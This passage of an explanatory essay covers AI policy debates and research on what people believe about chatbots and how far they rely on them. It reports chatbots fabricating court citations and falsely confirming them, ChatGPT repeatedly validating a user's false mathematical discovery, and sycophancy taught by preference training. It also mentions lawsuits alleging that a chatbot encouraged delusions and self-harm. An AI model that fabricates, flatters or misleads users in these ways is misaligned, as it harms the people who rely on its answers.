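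Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That reason doesn't support the idea that the bill was defeated by claims that AI was less intelligent than a house cat. The large companies had lobbied hard, and Newsom may also have feared that they would leave the state. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

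OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote within days that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company's model had improved itself and left the others behind. That autumn, the left-wing magazine *N+1* predicted that progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5", would stall and that the AI bubble would burst. Sacks wanted less regulation and the magazine was hostile to the industry, yet both treated one disappointing product as evidence about the whole technology. Within weeks of the magazine's article, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

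Sacks had a point against anyone who had predicted that one company would suddenly take an unbeatable lead. But most warnings about AI do not depend on that prediction. If several companies have equally capable systems, more people have to be careful, and each company has less time to do so.

### "A con"

The industry's critics used the same low estimate to argue for more control over companies. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They tell readers that AI will not replace their jobs but will make those jobs much worse. Bender has suggested replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" in any sentence to show how silly it is to ask whether AI understands. She accepts that some narrow uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers, work well.

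Andreessen and Bender would agree that AI is mathematics and has no mind. Andreessen concludes that the government should leave it alone, while Bender concludes that the government should protect people from the companies selling it. Their shared view of what AI is doesn't settle the question, because they disagree about companies, workers and what governments are for.

Critics on the left seem to believe both that employers will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. These beliefs are compatible, though some have called them inconsistent. As the novelist Cory Doctorow has warned, an employer who believes a sales pitch can dismiss competent people and replace them with a bad machine. This prediction depends on the machine staying bad. If it improves, the workers still lose their jobs, and a union that prepared only for the machine to fail will have little to propose.

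### A sceptical programme for safety

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a more careful scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant that people can stay in control of AI, and that it will change the economy over decades because institutions adopt new tools slowly, even if laboratories invent them quickly. They did not mean that AI is trivial, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

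One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of the cases. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to make hospitals and regulators cautious, which would slow the spread of AI where mistakes are most dangerous.

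Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI instead of trying to keep powerful models in few hands. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse will not work well. Email providers can look for suspicious links and senders regardless of who wrote the text. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to report accidents, laws to protect employees who raise concerns, and governments to fund research on risks. They oppose limiting advanced models to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and a single failure could then affect everyone.

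Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is wrong, and someone who expects superintelligence soon could support them. The disagreement is about what else to do. Slow adoption by hospitals gives little protection against a criminal who needs only one copy of a model, or against an accident inside the laboratory that built it. Resilience also takes time to build. If AI improves much faster than forecast, email filters may keep up, but defences against new diseases may not.

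### High estimates and the argument for racing

High estimates led people to opposite policies too. The signatories of the pause letter expected powerful AI and wanted to slow its development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States therefore had to build it before China did. Andreessen had also called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all, though he thought the technology was only mathematics.

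The argument for racing combines a high estimate of AI with the assumptions that the rival will not slow down, that the winner will be able to control what it builds, and that arriving a few months earlier gives a lasting advantage. If people lose control of the first superintelligence, it hardly matters which country built it. *Nature*'s editors were right that alarm can feed competition, but it does so only when people also make these assumptions.

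In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China accepted the argument and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI as capable as people. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and in July his government published a plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for tests of whether the most advanced models threatened national security. The administration that Sacks advised thus dismissed the "Doomers" while treating AI as powerful enough to decide the balance of power between nations.

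Chinese officials also combined ambition with concern. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that listed many ordinary risks, along with the possibility of AI one day seeking power and trying to escape human control. It is therefore wrong to tell Americans that China will never consider such dangers, though a sentence in a framework does not show that Chinese companies would agree to slow down.

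### Did the left give up its influence?

In early 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued that the left had dismissed AI and so let others decide its future. His essay in Transformer, *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*, all of which described chatbots as predicting or rearranging text without understanding. Kagan-Kans compared this to an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere and so is too little to matter. That argument leaves out how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, just as dismissing AI because it "just predicts the next word" leaves out what good prediction requires.

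Kagan-Kans thought the harm was political, because people who believe a bubble will burst by itself have no reason to plan for what happens if it doesn't. He found conservative magazines more willing to take the technology seriously, and cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

The technology writer Brian Merchant replied that the left was leading on the issue. Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations working on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, but her own work is evidence against part of his case, because her coalition assumes AI will have profound effects. She thought it made little political difference whether human-level AI was close, since the technology was already changing society. In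 her view, the left's weakness was that it talked about corporate power and "algorithmic bias" while conservatives talked about children, faith and the dignity of work. She also said her side had less money.

Some readers objected that the essay had quoted accurate criticism and then called it ignorance. One of them, a historian, wrote that humanities scholars worried mainly about students using AI before learning to write, and that this worry would remain even if AI wrote well.

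Kagan-Kans showed that the description of AI as autocomplete was common in several influential magazines. He didn't count how often those magazines disagreed with it, and he acknowledged that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders were taking AI seriously. He had little evidence that the slogan reduced the left's influence. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress at the time, which by itself explains why conservatives had more say over federal AI policy. The consultants' habits are also weak evidence, since people may avoid a tool because they dislike it, not because they think it doesn't work.

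### What experts' beliefs explain

If low estimates of AI reduce concern about its dangers, they should do so among the people who build it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

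Those who held the "tool" view knew less about research on AI safety. Field asked about "scalable oversight", ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the idea fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. He also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well. Field's summary mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it, but some of the others had also heard the term or knew a little about it.

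Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. His data are consistent with this but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks exaggerated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the differences in opinion. Opinion may also affect knowledge, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and their answers alone would produce some correlation.

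Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause. He gave each person one of four texts, including a passage by Russell, part of *Situational Awareness* and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a modest effect, but one short reading clearly did not persuade many sceptics.

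Another of his results shows that some people who thought advanced AI was far off still saw reason for concern. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Because the two figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

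### Rhetoric or events?

Research on AI safety was growing before the letters and ChatGPT. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that the yearly number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. Safety made up only about 2% of AI research over those years, even under a broad definition that includes fairness and reliability. The phrase "stochastic parrot" became popular during the same period and didn't stop the growth. The growth might have been faster without it, but nobody can measure that.

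Politicians' attention changed much more suddenly. For years Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had visited Washington to explain AI to members of Congress, and usually only a few of their aides came. After ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers and aides filled the room. The speaker and subject had not changed, so the difference probably came from ChatGPT, which lawmakers could try for themselves. Tudorache described a similar change in Brussels, saying in The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules* that ChatGPT had quickly removed any remaining doubts about the need for a law.

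The letters of 2023 came months later, and their effect is harder to separate from that of the attention ChatGPT had already attracted. On 17 April the members of Parliament drafting the Act published a letter in which they agreed with parts of the call for a pause and asked world leaders to hold a summit. But the copyright rule that Tudorache and Benifei proposed the same day had nothing to do with extinction. If the pause letter influenced that week's amendments, it was mainly by adding to the pressure to act.

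Safety researchers had a clearer influence on the details. In July 2023 a group of them suggested that any model trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations might be dangerous enough to need special rules. Negotiators in Brussels were looking for a way to single out the most capable models, and in December they chose the same kind of threshold but set it ten times lower.

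## What users believe about chatbots and how far they rely on them

Journalists and politicians argued over whether chatbots were "just autocomplete", but most Americans pictured them differently. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the full data and found that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", the most popular answer. Only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

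The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Among respondents, 39% chose the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means an AI system makes things up. Many of the rest took the word literally, to mean that the AI was creating images in its mind.

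Regular chatbot users understood how chatbots work no better than other people did. Of these users, 27% chose the next-word answer and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as everyone else. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%).

The "correct" answer in this poll is a simplification. By 2025 many chatbots could search the web before replying, so people who said that a chatbot looks things up were partly right, though they were wrong to think that it copies out an exact, stored answer.

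The poll did not offer "it thinks" as a choice, but people often talk about chatbots that way. *Where Information Comes From*, a CNTI study based on interviews in the United States and India, found that interviewees had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and fell back on words such as "thinking" and "reading". This doesn't show that they believed a chatbot has a mind, since people also say a car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it has wants.

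Chatbots have become the most familiar kind of AI. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in February which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots and science fiction, and 3% named search engines. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48%.

### Mistakes that each belief could cause

Mishra suspects that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. That is plausible, but the poll did not measure how much anyone relied on a chatbot. Each of the four beliefs could also lead to mistakes in either direction:

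| Belief about the chatbot | Share | How it could cause too much trust | How it could cause too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks up the answer | 45% | Users don't check facts that they think someone has stored and verified | Users don't try it on a new problem, since no database would contain the answer |
| It guesses the next words | 28% | Users know it can be wrong but stop checking because it is usually right | Users dismiss sound reasoning as a lucky guess |
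| It follows a script | 21% | Users think the company has approved every sentence | Users expect only stock replies |
| A person writes the answers | 6% | Users credit it with a person's judgement and sense of responsibility | Users leave out private details that it needs |

In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), two-thirds of people who used language models said they used them like search engines. This fits the belief that chatbots work like databases, but it may instead come from the old habit of typing questions into a box.

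### Caring, manipulative or without motives

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on changing what users believe about a chatbot. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Before the conversation, they told some people that the chatbot was caring, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. All three groups used the same two programs, with about half of each group talking to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA.

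Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to believe the description, compared with 79% of those told that it had no motives and only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and more effective. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, perhaps because GPT-3's replies adapted to what people wrote. People who expected a caring chatbot wrote more warmly, and GPT-3 answered in the same tone, which seemed to confirm what they had been told.

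The experiment is good evidence that an introduction can change what people think of a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about how far they rely on it, because a conversation about someone's feelings has no correct answer for them to accept or reject.

Milder differences in wording seem to matter much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, or who was responsible when it caused harm.

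A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe. They came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues could therefore detect a change in opinion when readers were given an explicit argument about danger. Reading the mechanical version once did little to change people's opinions, though years of exposure might do more. Critics who want journalists to stop writing that AI "thinks" may still be right that the word is inaccurate.

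### Why people who know less may want AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it, both in data from several countries and in six further studies. If mistaken beliefs put people off AI, those who knew least should have been the least willing to use it.

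Tully and colleagues traced the greater openness to AI among people who know less about it to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe. They did not seem more open because they thought AI was more capable, more ethical or less of a threat to humanity. The pattern did not hold in the same way for tasks that people thought didn't need human qualities.

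This is close to what Weizenbaum expected in 1966, when he wrote that explaining a program makes its magic crumble. Tully and colleagues warn companies that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. But people who want to use a chatbot won't necessarily believe its wrong answers. A person may enjoy an AI poem, which needs no checking, and still check medical advice. The research is therefore better evidence of who may be keen to use AI than of who will over-rely on it.

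### Telling people that a chatbot predicts words

No known trial has tested whether telling people "this is only a text predictor" helps them judge when to trust an answer. The closest trials included that explanation in a longer video or lesson.

In the second experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, which had 604 participants, one video presented language models as machines. It explained next-word prediction in under five minutes, with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the…" Viewers then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city where the government has banned diving.

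The machine video made no difference to overall reliance, as people gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time after watching it and 76% with no video. When Theta contradicted itself, those who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Agreeing less was a sensible response to a warning sign, but it didn't show better judgement of the answers, because half of the self-contradictory ones were correct. Across all groups, people were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself.

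Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a written explanation on 36 final-year students at Estonian schools. About half read that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, along with a description of its limitations and tips for using it. The others read only a general introduction. All of them then had to accept or reject ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

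| | Read the explanation | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right solution | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second row was statistically significant. The explanation seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes. With so few students, though, Puppart and Aru could have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. They also mention earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce it.

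Practice may help more than explanation alone. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why they fail, with practice in judging answers and rewriting questions. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, starting from suggested questions that sometimes left out essential information. Those who had attended the workshop accepted a poor question 52% of the time, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's reply was right.

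These results are encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning how the models work and how much from the practice.

### Warnings, feedback and money

General warnings often fail to make people more careful with AI. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers on AI-generated information did not substantially reduce people's trust in it. Some readers took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and one said they felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau studied people who classified shapes with help from an AI system that gradually got worse. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*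 reports that urging these people to be sceptical of the system did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

A warning can work better if it says when to be careful. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australian adults an animation or a set of pictures about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it about riskier problems averaged 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the pictures, compared with 3.1 for people who saw neither. Their intention to ask about less risky ones did not change. The animation and pictures therefore produced selective caution, which the Estonian lesson did not, but Ayre and colleagues measured only intentions, not whether people could recognise a bad answer.

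Finding out whether past answers were right has a much larger effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five puzzles with an assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. People working alone did no better than chance on the puzzles, so participants without feedback had no way to notice that the assistant was always wrong.

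Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that adding an explanation to an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, while adding sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers.

People might also not care enough to check. Valerio Capraro and colleagues tested this with a model that was usually wrong on the questions they had chosen. According to The Next Web's article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people who could consult the model were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying people for correct answers raised the 9% to 16%, so lack of effort explains part of the gap, but most of it remained.

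Users don't always rely on chatbots too much. In 14.6% of attempts in the field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students taking a quiz ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly, which was more common than following a wrong suggestion. The difference from the laboratory results may reflect how often ChatGPT was wrong, since students could follow a wrong suggestion only when it gave one.

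### Invented court citations

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-documented example of a mistaken belief about chatbots causing over-reliance. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers for a client suing an airline, used ChatGPT to find earlier decisions that supported the client's case. He told the court he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", and described it as a kind of super search engine. Two years later, 45% of Americans held the same belief, that chatbots look up their answers in a database. When Schwartz wondered whether one of the cases was real, he asked ChatGPT, which wrongly answered that it was.

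Schwartz had a motive to say this, since an honest mistake usually earns a lighter penalty than deceit. But he asked ChatGPT his question before he was in trouble, and the question makes sense only if he thought the program could check. His firm's legal database also contributed, because it gave only limited access to federal cases, which was why he tried ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them.

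After the publicity around this case, ignorance became a less convincing explanation. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases around the world involving invented material, many from people without a lawyer. In one, lawyers defending Alabama's prison system filed false citations from ChatGPT. The lawyer responsible knew his firm's rules on AI and said he had not checked the citations because he was rushing to file. Time pressure explains that error better than any belief about how ChatGPT works.

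Knowing that language models invent sources helps only if a person remembers to check, and even experts can forget. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and misinformation, knew about the problem when he gave evidence in 2024 in support of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, but his statement cited two articles that did not exist. He explained that he had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and that the model had apparently filled in places he had marked for a citation.

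### Delusions and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Some users have come to believe false things over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number π. *The New York Times* reported that over three weeks and about 300 hours, he became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him. He finally asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the idea, and it replied that the idea was almost certainly false.

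Brooks showed some skepticism by repeatedly asking for a check, but like Schwartz, he made the mistake of asking ChatGPT to check its own answers. The ELIZA effect may have played a part, but ELIZA mostly repeated users' own words, while ChatGPT supplied new and detailed falsehoods.

ChatGPT's design is at least as good an explanation as Brooks's beliefs about it. Post-training on human preferences can teach a model to flatter, because people often like flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable, and admitted it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. In experiments on personal conflicts, people who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to make peace with the other person than those who talked to one that didn't flatter them.

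Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels could prevent this. They instructed a chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified, then had 2,610 people talk to it about a real quarrel. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly reduced people's trust in it, but they remained just as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise. Adding that this harms relationships did not help either, so a correct belief about the chatbot was evidently not enough to protect people from its flattery.

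Nobody knows how often chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill already, and some would have become ill without a chatbot, so the figure is a guide to how many people could be at risk, not a count of those ChatGPT has harmed.

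Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026), the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

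The states' case depends partly on the claim that parents and users thought ChatGPT was safe because of what OpenAI told them. A person can hold that belief about how the product behaves without any idea of how it works. The states also blame the product itself, and if they are right about that, some users would have been harmed whatever they believed.

### Doctors who did worse than the model

The best-known case of under-reliance is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' diagnoses, although it did far better on its own.

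Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, looked at the doctors' conversations with GPT-4 and told *The New York Times* what he thought had gone wrong. Many doctors did not change their minds when its answers contradicted their views. Most used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions such as whether one disease raises the risk of another. Only a few pasted in the whole case and asked for a diagnosis.

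The second observation fits the database belief, which in this case led people to get too little from a model. But Rodman was interpreting records afterward, and nobody had asked the doctors how they thought GPT-4 worked. Habit and lack of training would produce the same questions. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also somewhat unfair to the doctors, because a researcher had carefully written its prompt.

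Later results suggest that training and design matter. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors 20 hours of training in using AI, then let half of them use GPT-4o. Those with access to the model scored 71% on diagnosis, compared with 43% for the rest. Both groups were trained, so the trial does not show how much the training contributed to the gain.

At clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, a language model checked clinicians' decisions in the background and showed a red warning when it detected a serious problem. At first, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of relevant visits. After Penda trained them, encouraged them to use the system and tracked their responses, this fell to about 20%. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Penda made several changes at once, but none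 was mainly an explanation of how language models work.

Members of the public have even more trouble drawing on a model's knowledge. Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in February 2026 on a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain decided what to do about invented medical problems. When the language models were given the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. They often left out important symptoms, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion among several wrong ones. Even someone who trusts a model completely can fail to tell it about a symptom.

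Doctors can also rely on a model too much. In another trial, Qazi and colleagues gave a language model's advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had completed the same 20 hours of training. For half of the doctors, they inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. Their training had covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically, so ignorance of its limits is not a good explanation for the lower scores. Doctors who need advice on a case cannot always tell when that advice is wrong.
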